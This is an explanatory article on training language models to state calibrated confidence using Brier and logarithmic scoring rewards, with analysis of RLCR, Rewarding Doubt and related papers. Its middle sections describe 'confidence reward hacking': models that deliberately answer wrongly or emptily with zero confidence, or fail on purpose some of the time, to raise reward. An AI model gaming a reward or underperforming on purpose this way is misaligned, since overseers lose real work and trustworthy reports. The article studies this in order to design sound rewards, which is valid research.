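# Brier and logarithmic scores on stated confidence in reinforcement learning rewards

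## Correctness rewards, stated confidence and scoring rules

The Brier score and the logarithmic score grade a stated probability against the actual outcome. Glenn Brier published the Brier score in a meteorological journal in 1950 as a way to check forecasts. Since 2024, researchers have also built both scores into the rewards that train language models, so that a model states how likely each of its answers is to be right. The stated probability is useful only if it reflects the model's actual confidence, and the model should still give the best answer it can find. Whether a single reward can achieve both is mostly a mathematical question.

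### Training on right and wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a loop. The model writes responses to a question, a program gives each response a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

DeepSeek used a reward of this kind to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler checked the code against test cases. The model received a second, equally weighted reward for following the prescribed layout, but DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition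 for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Now let the model also write a number q between 0 and 1 as its chance of being right. This is its stated confidence; papers usually call it verbalized confidence. Write a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, p for the true chance that the answer is right, and f(q) and g(q) for the total reward of a right and a wrong answer. Under the right-or-wrong reward, f(q) = 1 and g(q) = 0 whatever q is. The expected reward is therefore

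p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p,

and q does not appear in it. A model that writes 0.99 after every answer earns exactly what it would earn by writing 0.01, so the reward does nothing to pull stated confidence towards the truth.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else favours guessing. "I don't know" earns 0, while a guess with a one in ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this with a student who bluffs in an exam that gives no marks for a blank. They imagine two models that are identical except that one signals its uncertainty correctly and the other always guesses when unsure. The one that guesses gets the higher score. They mainly criticise the benchmarks developers use to compare finished models, but the same arithmetic applies when the 0 or 1 is a training reward.

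### What "the chance that this answer is right" means

A stated confidence of 0.7 can make sense even for an answer that the model has already written, which is either right or wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the objective probability is 0 or 1 by then, but a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, similarly define p as the likelihood of being right given the model's internal state of knowledge.

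If a model is asked for a stranger's birthday and nothing in its training data bears on it, any date it names has about a 1 in 365 chance of being correct. If the data place the birthday in autumn, an autumn date has about a 1 in 91 chance. Even when the model names the same date for the same person, the chance that the date is correct depends on the evidence.

Computation changes p in the same way. After a quick sketch of a solution to an equation, the answer might have p = 0.6. Once the model has substituted it back and found that it fits, the same answer might have p = 0.95. So p is the probability that the answer is right, given what the model has worked out by the time it writes q. One can think of it as the frequency of right answers among all cases in which the model has reached the same point with the same evidence.

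The trainer can't determine p from a single answer, because it sees only a, which is 1 or 0. Bani-Harouni and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised training therefore has to estimate p for every example before it can teach the model to state it, and the model then learns any errors in those estimates.

### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

A model is calibrated when the answers it gives with confidence x are right a fraction x of the time. This means P(a = 1 | q = x) = x for every x from 0 to 1, where q is the stated confidence and a = 1 marks a correct answer. Of a hundred answers given at 0.8, eighty should be right. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a 2026 article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, gives the example of a miscalibrated model that claims to be 95 percent sure and is right half the time.

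Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one number. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers. It states 0.9 for five of them, and three of those are right; it states 0.4 for the other five, and two of those are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the second has none, so

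ECE = ½ · 0.3 + ½ · 0 = 0.15.

Zero is the best possible value.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The five right and five wrong answers above form 25 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, the wrong answer in 4, and the other 12 are ties, so the AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60. A value of 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

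A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the model had stated 0.5 for all ten answers, its ECE would be 0 and its AUROC 0.5. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check. Calibration therefore does not show that the model is stating q = p for every answer, although doing so would produce calibration. Halving every stated confidence, by contrast, leaves AUROC unchanged and can make ECE much worse. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found a milder case on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, where ECE was about the same before and after their training (0.28 and 0.29) while AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

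Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using the right-or-wrong reward, which ignores stated confidence. The training questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. After training, they appended a sentence to the model's output asking for its confidence as a number. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 63.0%, ECE 0.37 and AUROC 0.50. A model with this accuracy that always stated 100 percent confidence would get the same ECE, since 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, and the same AUROC, since a constant confidence cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On six other datasets, the average accuracy was 53.9% and the average ECE was 0.46, which again matches the gap between 100 percent confidence and the accuracy.

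Training only partly caused this overconfidence. Before training, the same model was already badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA, where its accuracy was 39.7%, and 0.40 on the unfamiliar datasets, where its accuracy was 53.3%. After training, the error fell on HotpotQA, most likely because more of the model's near-certain answers were right. On the unfamiliar datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the error grew. The statement in MIT EECS's article that ordinary training made calibration worse than in the base model is correct for the unfamiliar datasets but not for HotpotQA.

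### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a stated probability, q, against what happened, a. It needs only these two values, and the trainer can see both. The rule is proper if its expected grade is best when q = p, and strictly proper if no other q does as well.

The absolute distance |q − a| is not a proper penalty for stated confidence. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p). When p is above one half, this falls as q rises, so a model with p = 0.7 minimizes its expected penalty by stating 1 instead of 0.7.

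Squaring the distance repairs the fault. The Brier score is the penalty (q − a)², which lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain q, and the square is zero only at q = p, so honesty is the unique optimum.

The logarithmic score is ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. It is never positive, and higher is better. (Damani and colleagues put a minus sign in front and treat it as a loss, which changes nothing of substance.) For p strictly between 0 and 1, the expected score and its derivative in q are

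p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) and p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q).

The derivative is zero only at q = p and decreases as q rises, so q = p is the unique maximum. Bani-Harouni and colleagues give the same proof for their reward.

Here are both rules for an answer with p = 0.7, when the model understates its chance, states it honestly, or overstates it.

| Stated q | Brier if right | Brier if wrong | Expected Brier (lower is better) | Log if right | Log if wrong | Expected log (higher is better) |
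|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.210 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.611 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.273 | −0.05 | −3.00 | −0.935 |

The honest row scores best under both rules, but they penalize the errors differently. Compared with honesty, stating 0.5 worsens the Brier score by 0.04 and stating 0.95 worsens it by about 0.06, roughly one and a half times as much. The logarithmic score worsens by 0.08 and 0.32, a ratio of nearly four. The ratios differ because, as q approaches 1, the Brier penalty for a wrong answer approaches 1, whereas the logarithmic score for a wrong answer, ln(1 − q), falls without limit.

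Both proofs hold the answer fixed and vary only q. A language model in training also chooses its answer, and properness alone does not constrain that choice.

### PPO and GRPO

A training algorithm uses the reward to update the model. One such algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) first tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO uses the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. In a language model, the actions are tokens, the word pieces that make up its text. PPO estimates the expected reward with a value function, a second predictor trained for that purpose. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. PPO reuses each batch of responses for several updates and limits how far they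 can go. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one rises above a set limit (say, 1.2) for a positive advantage, or falls below one (say, 0.8) for a negative advantage, moving it further does not improve the training objective.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Shao, Wang and colleagues, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO keeps PPO's limited update but drops the value function, which in PPO is typically another model of comparable size and takes up a lot of memory. Instead, GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and calculates each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if 4 of 16 responses are right, and the reward is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response then has an advantage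 of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

GRPO relies on comparing samples within a group, so it often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16.

The three methods that matter most here are *SaySelf*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues (May 2024), *Rewarding Doubt*, by Bani-Harouni and colleagues (March 2025), and RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), by Damani and colleagues (July 2025). Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained with PPO, and Damani and colleagues used a modified GRPO.

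## Why a scoring rule alone can reward wrong answers

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for honestly stating its confidence in an answer, but not necessarily for answering correctly. If the score is the whole reward, a model can earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

### The surely wrong answer

The argument runs as follows.

1. For a fixed answer, with a fixed chance p of being right, a proper rule pays best when q = p.
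2. Nobody hands the model its answer. The model writes it, and so chooses p as well as q.
3. For almost any question, the model can write something that is certain to be wrong, such as an empty answer or a line of gibberish. For that answer, p = 0.
4. Stating q = 0 is then honest, and the Brier penalty is (0 − 0)² = 0, the best there is.

This is consistent with the proof that the Brier score is proper, which applies when the forecaster can't influence the outcome, as with a weather forecaster predicting rain. A language model chooses the answer it is stating confidence in, so it can always make that answer wrong.

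The size of the temptation follows from the honest value V(p), the expected reward for an answer with chance p of being right when the model states q = p. At q = p, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p). If the reward is that penalty with a minus sign, then

V(p) = −p(1 − p).

For the logarithmic score, V(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which has the same shape.

| Chance of being right, p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
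|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(p), Brier only | 0 | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 | 0 |
| V(p), logarithmic only | 0 | −0.33 | −0.61 | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.33 | 0 |

When a model accurately states its chance of being correct, a scoring rule alone gives an answer that is certain to be wrong the same expected reward as one that is certain to be right, and more than any uncertain answer. Being certain to fail is easier in practice because it doesn't require knowing the answer. Even among sincere attempts, an answer that is less likely to be correct can earn more. Under the Brier score, an answer with a 0.1 probability of being correct has a higher expected reward than one with a 0.7 probability.

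Other proper rules share part of this problem. For any of them, V(p) is the highest value that p · f(q) + (1 − p) · g(q) can reach over all q. For each q, that expression is a straight line in p, and the maximum of a family of straight lines is convex. V therefore reaches its highest value at p = 0, at p = 1 or at both, and properness does not determine which.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call the resulting behaviour confidence reward hacking. The model deliberately answers wrongly, with low confidence, because it gets more reward that way than for an honest attempt. A refusal also counts if the grader marks it wrong. The paper also shows that a model can lower its chance of success to any level below its best. Suppose its best attempt is right with probability p. For any r below p, it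 can make that attempt with probability r/p, write gibberish the rest of the time, and always state r as its confidence. Its answers are then right with probability r, and its expected reward is V(r). If V(r) exceeds V(p) for some r below p, the model gets more reward by doing worse. Because V bends upwards, V(0) must then exceed V(p) as well, and the expected reward for writing only gibberish is at least as high as for the mixture.

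The reward stops favouring deliberate wrong answers only when the format rules out answers that are certain to be wrong. If a model must answer yes or no, and "yes" is right with probability p, then "no" is right with probability 1 − p. Both answers get the same expected Brier score if the model states its confidence accurately, since V(p) = V(1 − p), so the reward gives the model no reason to choose the likelier one.

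### Training on the score alone

Damani and colleagues ran this experiment as a comparison for their own method. They had already trained Qwen2.5-7B with the right-or-wrong reward, and the resulting model answered 63.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly. They then trained that model further on the Brier score alone, applying the updates to the whole response: the reasoning, the answer, an analysis of possible errors in the answer, and the stated confidence.

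Accuracy fell to zero on HotpotQA and the six unfamiliar datasets. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. Its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00, and its AUROC was undefined because there were no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. Damani and colleagues note that a penalty for drifting from the starting model might reduce the collapse but would not remove the pressure towards lower accuracy.

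The starting model stated nearly full confidence every time, so its average Brier penalty was 0.37, the same as its error rate. Stating a confidence of 0.63 every time would have cut the penalty to 0.63 · 0.37, or about 0.23, and refusing to answer cut it to 0.

Tan and colleagues found the same collapse with both scores. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, using a variant of GRPO. Their four datasets were two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K), HotpotQA, and a harder version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed. They grouped the questions by difficulty. With a right-or-wrong reward, accuracy ranged from 21% on the hardest group to 95% on the easiest, but with the Brier score alone or the logarithmic score alone, it was 0.03% or less in every group.

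Training on the Brier score alone eliminated almost every right answer even on the easy BigMath questions, where the model trained for correctness got 95% right. An honest attempt at these questions with p = 0.95 has an average Brier penalty of only 0.0475. The model likely stopped attempting them because the same refusal works for every question, so the hard questions, where refusing improves the score most, also make refusals more common on the easy ones, and nothing in the reward counteracts this.

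Both scores drove accuracy to almost zero in these runs, even though the Brier score is bounded and the logarithmic score is not. Boundedness alone therefore does not prevent the loss of accuracy, and any advantage of the Brier score has to come from how it combines with a reward for correct answers.

### Freezing the answer

A proper scoring rule works as intended when the answer is fixed, so one remedy is to train only the confidence the model states after it writes its answer.

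During training in *Rewarding Doubt*, by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, the model first answers the question. It then takes the question and its answer as input and writes its confidence in a separate step. PPO adjusts only that second step, so the answer is part of the state and the confidence tokens are the actions. A gibberish answer would still earn a good score, but PPO does not reinforce gibberish answers for earning that score.

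The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the training program divides by ten to get q. The reward is the logarithmic score. Since ln 0 is infinite, Bani-Harouni and colleagues restrict q to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring. They also rescale the reward to run from −1 to 1 and give −3 to any output that breaks the required format.

Before rescaling, the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.30 at confidence 9 and 6.91 at confidence 10. For a right answer, moving from 9 to 10 raises the score by only 0.10. Stating 10 therefore gives a higher expected score than stating 9 only if p, the probability that the answer is right, is above about 0.98.

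The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, without the supporting documents. An answer counted as right if its word overlap with an accepted answer passed a threshold. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared the trained model with several other ways to get a confidence, among them these three:

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
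| Untrained model, asked for a number | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Agreement among ten sampled chains of reasoning | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Probe trained on the model's internal activations | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

Calibration error fell by more than 90%, and accuracy did not change. The probe, a small separate network that predicts whether an answer is right, had a slightly lower ECE than *Rewarding Doubt*, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. *Rewarding Doubt* had a clearly higher AUROC. The untrained model mostly rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10, while the trained model used much more of the scale.

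Results varied more on other models. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.32 to 0.09 for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.36 to 0.13 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.53 to 0.15 for Qwen-2.5-3B. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in each case, falling for Llama and rising for the others. Freezing the answer removes the incentive to answer badly, but the same weights produce the answer and the confidence, so an update meant for the confidence can still change the answers slightly.

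The calibration that the Llama-3 model learned on TriviaQA carried over better to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, than to CommonsenseQA. On MedQA, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11, compared with 0.45 without training.

Damani and colleagues tried a version of the same remedy. They again trained their correctness-trained model with only the Brier score, but this time they masked the reasoning and the answer so that the updates reached only the analysis and the confidence. The mask works because both of these come after the answer in their format. If the score also trained the reasoning that leads to the answer, the model could again learn to score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

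The collapse disappeared. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%, and ECE was 0.08, down from an initial 0.37, but AUROC was only 0.53. The average Brier penalty was 0.24, almost exactly what a model with the same accuracy would get by stating 0.62 every time. The masked model seems to have learned mainly how often it is right overall, and very little about which answers to doubt.

It is hard to say why *Rewarding Doubt* did so much better at separating correct from incorrect answers, because the model, the questions, the scoring rule and the algorithm all differed. The starting model may matter most. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen confidence statements that the model sometimes makes, and a model that almost always states full confidence rarely makes any others. Damani and colleagues likewise suspect that their correctness-trained model was a poor place to start because its outputs were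 less varied. They also suggest that learning to answer and learning to state confidence help each other when they happen together. The model trained with their combined reward reached an AUROC of 0.69 on the same questions, which fits either explanation.

*SaySelf* used a quadratic reward rather than a logarithmic one. Tan and colleagues describe a supervised stage that teaches the model to state confidences based on how often its answers proved right, followed by reinforcement learning with a Brier-based reward. The supervised stage gives the model a better starting point than the one Damani and colleagues used for their masked run, but it does not change the optimum. If a quadratic score has no separate reward for right answers, a model that honestly states its probability p of being right has an expected score of −p(1 − p), up to a constant and a change of scale. Refusal is therefore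 still the best policy if the updates can change the answer. Whether a run reaches that policy depends on how long it lasts and how far the model may drift.

Damani and colleagues say that *SaySelf* and *Rewarding Doubt* optimize only calibration and can therefore harm accuracy. They present the setup of their collapsed run as the most direct way to apply such rewards to reasoning models. The warning is misplaced for *Rewarding Doubt*, which never used the score to train the answer, and accuracy held up.

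Training with the answer frozen cannot improve the answer. If the model could raise p from 0.6 to 0.9 by checking its work, a frozen-answer reward would not encourage it to check. A developer can train for correctness first and confidence afterwards, as in the masked run, and keep the accuracy of the first stage. But then the two skills never develop together, and the model carries any habits from the first stage into the second. The alternative is to train both at once, either by adding a correctness reward to the score or by crediting the answer and the confidence separately.

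### Experts who recommend and forecast

Economists and computer scientists studied this problem well before anyone trained a language model to state its confidence. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. The company asks an expert how likely each is to make a profit, picks the likelier one, and pays the expert according to the forecast and the result. It never finds out how the other investment would have gone. For a language model, the investment corresponds to the answer, profit to being right, and the forecast to q.

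Paying for accurate forecasts can also lead the company to make the worse investment. Suppose the company currently puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and pays the expert for improving on those figures under a quadratic score. The expert believes the true chances are 1/3 and 2/5. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast needed no correction. If the expert instead reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, which the expert believes is the worse investment, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

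Chen and colleagues prove that a rule can strictly reward honesty about every option, whatever decision follows, only if the company has a nonzero chance of choosing each option. The rule must then divide each score by that probability. The company must also sometimes make an investment it believes is bad.

A trainer with an answer key can check answers that the model did not choose, which the company cannot. For a question with four options, the trainer could ask for a probability for each option and score all four. The model would then have no control over what it is forecasting, and an ordinary proper rule would be enough. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) applies the same idea to advice in general, scoring a recommendation against an outside outcome whether or not anyone follows it. Open-ended questions have too many possible answers to score them all, so Damani and colleagues ask for one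 answer and the model's confidence in it.

In the remaining case, the expert recommends a single option and forecasts only its result. Othman and Sandholm analysed this in 2010 for two outcomes, good and bad, which correspond to an answer being right or wrong. They found scoring rules under which the expert always recommends the option they think best and forecasts its result honestly. Chen and colleagues extended this to more outcomes and more kinds of preference. An honest expert recommends the option with the highest expected score, so the company needs a scoring rule that ranks the options as the company does.

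In the notation used here, that ranking is V(p). A trainer who wants right answers needs V to rise with p. The Brier score on its own has V(p) = −p(1 − p), which ranks answers by how predictable they are. It would suit someone who wanted to avoid surprises and didn't mind failure. (Chen and colleagues formally exclude the logarithmic score, because it can be minus infinity, but say that their results extend to such rules easily.)

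Othman and Sandholm also proved that no symmetric scoring rule works when the company always takes the option with the best forecast, a result that *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) restates for more general preferences. For right and wrong answers, symmetry means that f(q) = g(1 − q), so correctly predicting a failure earns as much as correctly predicting a success with the same confidence. Then V(p) = V(1 − p), which makes certain failure worth as much as certain success, so V cannot keep rising as p goes from 0 to 1. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both symmetric. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes using two or more experts whose scores add up to a constant, so that one gains only what the others lose. In training, that would mean having several models compete on each question.

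*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes every rule that works for a single expert. Each amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project's success, at prices that rise with the number of shares. The expert buys until the price reaches what a share is worth, which reveals the forecast. Owning the shares then makes the expert want the project to succeed. The expert must never hold a negative number of shares, because that would be a bet on failure.

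This explains what is wrong with the Brier score as a complete reward. Let one share pay 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because a² = a when a is 0 or 1,

−(q − a)² = (2q − 1) · a − q².

Under the Brier score, a model that states confidence q receives a reward of −q² if its answer is wrong and (2q − 1) − q² if it is right. Being right therefore raises the reward by 0.8 at q = 0.9, but lowers it by 0.6 at q = 0.2 and by 1 at q = 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a similar example, in which the Brier score leads an expert to recommend an option that is sure to turn out badly over a better one with an uncertain result.

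They prove that, with several possible outcomes, a rule that secures the best recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended option, not about the rest of the forecast. This limit doesn't matter when an answer is either right or wrong, because p is then both the expected value and the whole forecast.

The setting Chen and colleagues study closely resembles language model training but differs in two ways. They assume that experts already have their beliefs, and do not model what it takes to improve them. A language model's p depends on how long it reasons and on what training has taught it, and raising p is usually the point of the training. The theorems also assume that an expert finds the option with the highest expected payment. Training only makes high-reward responses more common among those the model happens to produce, so a loophole can go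 unused for a whole run, and a sound reward does not ensure that the model finds the best answer.

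## When a combined reward keeps both incentives

If the score on confidence is the whole reward, a surely wrong answer given with zero confidence earns as much as a surely right answer given with full confidence. Adding a reward for correctness favours the right answer, but the added reward has to be large enough. Damani and colleagues split the requirement into two incentives. The calibration incentive holds if, for any fixed answer, expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right. The correctness incentive holds if V(p), the expected reward with honest confidence, never falls as p rises.

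With both incentives in place, no combination of answer and stated confidence has a higher expected reward than the model's best available answer with honest confidence. Suppose that best answer has chance p* of being right, and any other answer has chance p. The calibration incentive caps the other answer's expected reward at V(p), which it earns when the stated confidence is honest. The correctness incentive makes V(p) at most V(p*), the expected reward of the best answer with honest confidence.

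### A constant bonus leaves calibration alone

Let S(q, a) be a proper scoring rule written as a penalty, and let the reward be λa − S(q, a), where λ is the correctness bonus. For an answer with chance p of being right, the expected reward is

λp − [p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)].

The first term does not contain q, so the q that minimizes the expected penalty in the brackets also maximizes the whole reward. For a proper rule, that is q = p. The calibration incentive therefore remains with a bonus of any size.

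The bonus does have to be constant. Suppose a developer wants to pay more for right answers that the model gives confidently, and adds q instead of 1 when the answer is right. With the Brier penalty, the reward is aq − (q − a)², and its expected value is

pq − (q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is p − 2(q − p), which is zero at q = 1.5p. A model with p = 0.4 therefore earns the most by stating 0.6, and a model with p of 2/3 or more earns the most by stating 1. With a bonus that varies with confidence, stating q = p can earn the most only if the reward for wrong answers changes to match.

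### The slope of the honest value

The correctness incentive depends on how V changes with p. By definition,

V(p) = p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p),

where f and g are the total rewards for right and wrong answers. The product rule gives

V′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p)].

The bracket is zero. To see why, hold p fixed and let only q vary. The expected reward is then p · f(q) + (1 − p) · g(q), with slope p · f′(q) + (1 − p) · g′(q). The calibration incentive puts the maximum at q = p, and the slope at a smooth maximum is zero. What remains is

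V′(p) = f(p) − g(p).

A small rise in p turns a few wrong answers into right ones, and each of those answers earns f(p) − g(p) more reward. The honest confidence q also shifts slightly, but this barely changes the expected reward because q is near its optimum.

The same relation holds without derivatives. Of the straight lines whose maximum is V, the one for stated confidence q has slope f(q) − g(q). It touches V where p = q and never rises above it. Mathematicians call such a slope a subgradient. *Generative Adversarial Nets for Robust Scatter Estimation* (2019), a statistics paper, credits the general result for two outcomes to Leonard Savage: a scoring rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function in this way. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) uses the same fact to derive a formula for proper rules that needs no continuity. The relation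 also lets a developer start from a convex V and work out the reward:

f(q) = V(q) + (1 − q) · V′(q) and g(q) = V(q) − q · V′(q).

V never falls if f(q) ≥ g(q) at every q, so the correctness incentive requires only that the reward for a right answer is never lower than the reward for a wrong one at the same stated confidence. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's terms, f(q) − g(q) is the number of shares the expert holds.

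Checking the condition at q = 0 is enough. Because V is convex, its slope never decreases, so the gap between f and g is smallest there. Under a proper rule, f never falls and g never rises as q increases. So if f(0) ≥ g(0), every right answer earns at least as much reward as every wrong answer, even when their stated confidences differ.

### RLCR's reward

RLCR uses a bonus of 1 and the plain Brier score, so the reward is a − (q − a)². A right answer earns f(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q², and a wrong one earns g(q) = −q². The gap is 2q, which is never negative. The expected reward is

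p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

Both incentives appear in the last form. The squared term penalizes stating any confidence other than p, and without it the reward is V(p) = p², which increases over the whole range from p = 0 to p = 1.

If an answer has probability p = 0.7 of being correct, honestly stating a confidence of 0.7 earns an average combined reward of 0.49, compared with 0.45 for stating 0.5 and 0.40 for stating 1. Gibberish with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. Under the Brier score alone, the honest attempt would average −0.21, which is less than the 0 for gibberish.

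A bonus of 1 for right answers is the smallest that keeps both incentives with the Brier score. At a stated confidence of q = 0, the Brier penalty is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the bonus exactly offsets the difference and both answers earn 0.

### How heavy the Brier term can be

A developer who cares more about calibration might give the Brier term a weight k and use a − k(q − a)². The expected Brier penalty at q = p is p(1 − p), so

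V(p) = p − kp(1 − p) = (1 − k)p + kp².

The slope is 1 − k + 2kp, which equals 1 − k at p = 0. The reward therefore passes for weights k up to 1 and fails for larger ones. Here is the honest value for the plain correctness reward and for three weights.

| Chance of being right, p | Correctness only (k = 0) | k = 1/3 | k = 1 (RLCR) | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
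| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

RLCR passes the test, but it gives little reward for improving answers that are unlikely to be correct. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.15 adds 0.02 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 0.18. The plain correctness reward adds 0.10 in both cases. On any single question, the answer more likely to be correct still has the higher expected reward under RLCR. But the model uses the same weights for every question, and when an update helps on some questions and hurts on others, changes on questions the model is already likely to get right have a larger effect on RLCR's reward.

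Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tried k = 1/3 for a related reason. They were training models that search for evidence before answering. At k = 1, the lowest reward for a right answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one, and they worried this might make learning sensitive to the mix of training questions. With k = 1/3, a right answer earns at least 2/3 and a wrong one at most 0. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.15 now adds 0.073 to the expected reward.

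Xuan and colleagues describe the tie at k = 1 as a loophole for "safe failure". This overstates the problem at the optimum, because the tie occurs only at confidence 0, and any answer with some chance of being right has a positive expected reward when its confidence is stated honestly. The practical concern is fair, since an attempt with p = 0.1 earns on average only 0.01 more than a refusal. Lowering k to 1/3, however, makes the incentive for calibration a third as strong. Misstating confidence by 0.3 then reduces the average reward by 0.03, compared with 0.09 at k = 1.

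At k = 2, the reward no longer always favors the answer more likely to be correct. With confidence 0, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is V(p) = 2p² − p. This falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.125 at p = 1/4, then rises to 0 at p = 1/2. A model whose best answer has a chance between 0 and 1/2 of being correct therefore does better by writing gibberish with confidence 0.

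When k = 2, V rises between 1/4 and 1/2, so a slightly better answer earns slightly more, but certain failure still earns more than either answer. For any k above 1, the turning point is (k − 1)/(2k), and an honest attempt breaks even with certain failure at twice that value, (k − 1)/k. Tan and colleagues classify these rewards as safe above the turning point. That holds only if the model cannot get below the turning point, and a model that can write gibberish can get below it. Their discussion of experiments with k = 2 uses the break-even point of 1/2.

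A model can also raise its reward here by failing on purpose only some of the time, the strategy Tan and colleagues describe. Suppose k = 2 and the model's best attempt has p = 0.4, which gives an expected reward of −0.08. Making that attempt one time in eight and always stating 0.05 raises the expected reward to −0.045. Stating 0.4 when it tries and 0 when it doesn't would raise it further, to −0.01. With these separate confidences, replacing an attempt with gibberish raises the expected reward by 0.08 each time, so a model that occasionally fails on purpose already gains from doing so slightly more often.

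This kind of failure can be hard to notice. Questions with p above one half are still worth attempting at k = 2, so the model may give up only on the harder ones. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy may even rise during training while this happens.

Some developers may want a model to refuse when its chance of being right is below a threshold t. With the weighted Brier reward, the break-even formula gives k = 1/(1 − t), so refusing below 0.3 requires a weight of about 1.43. Tan and colleagues suggest another method, which subtracts f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. Applied to RLCR's reward with t = 0.3, this gives an honest attempt an expected reward of V(p) = (p − 0.3)². A refusal that the grader marks wrong earns 0.09 at confidence 0, and an honest attempt earns more than that only if p is above 0.6. V(p) is lowest at t, but the model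 would keep refusing until its chance of being right reached 2t.

### The condition on the correctness bonus

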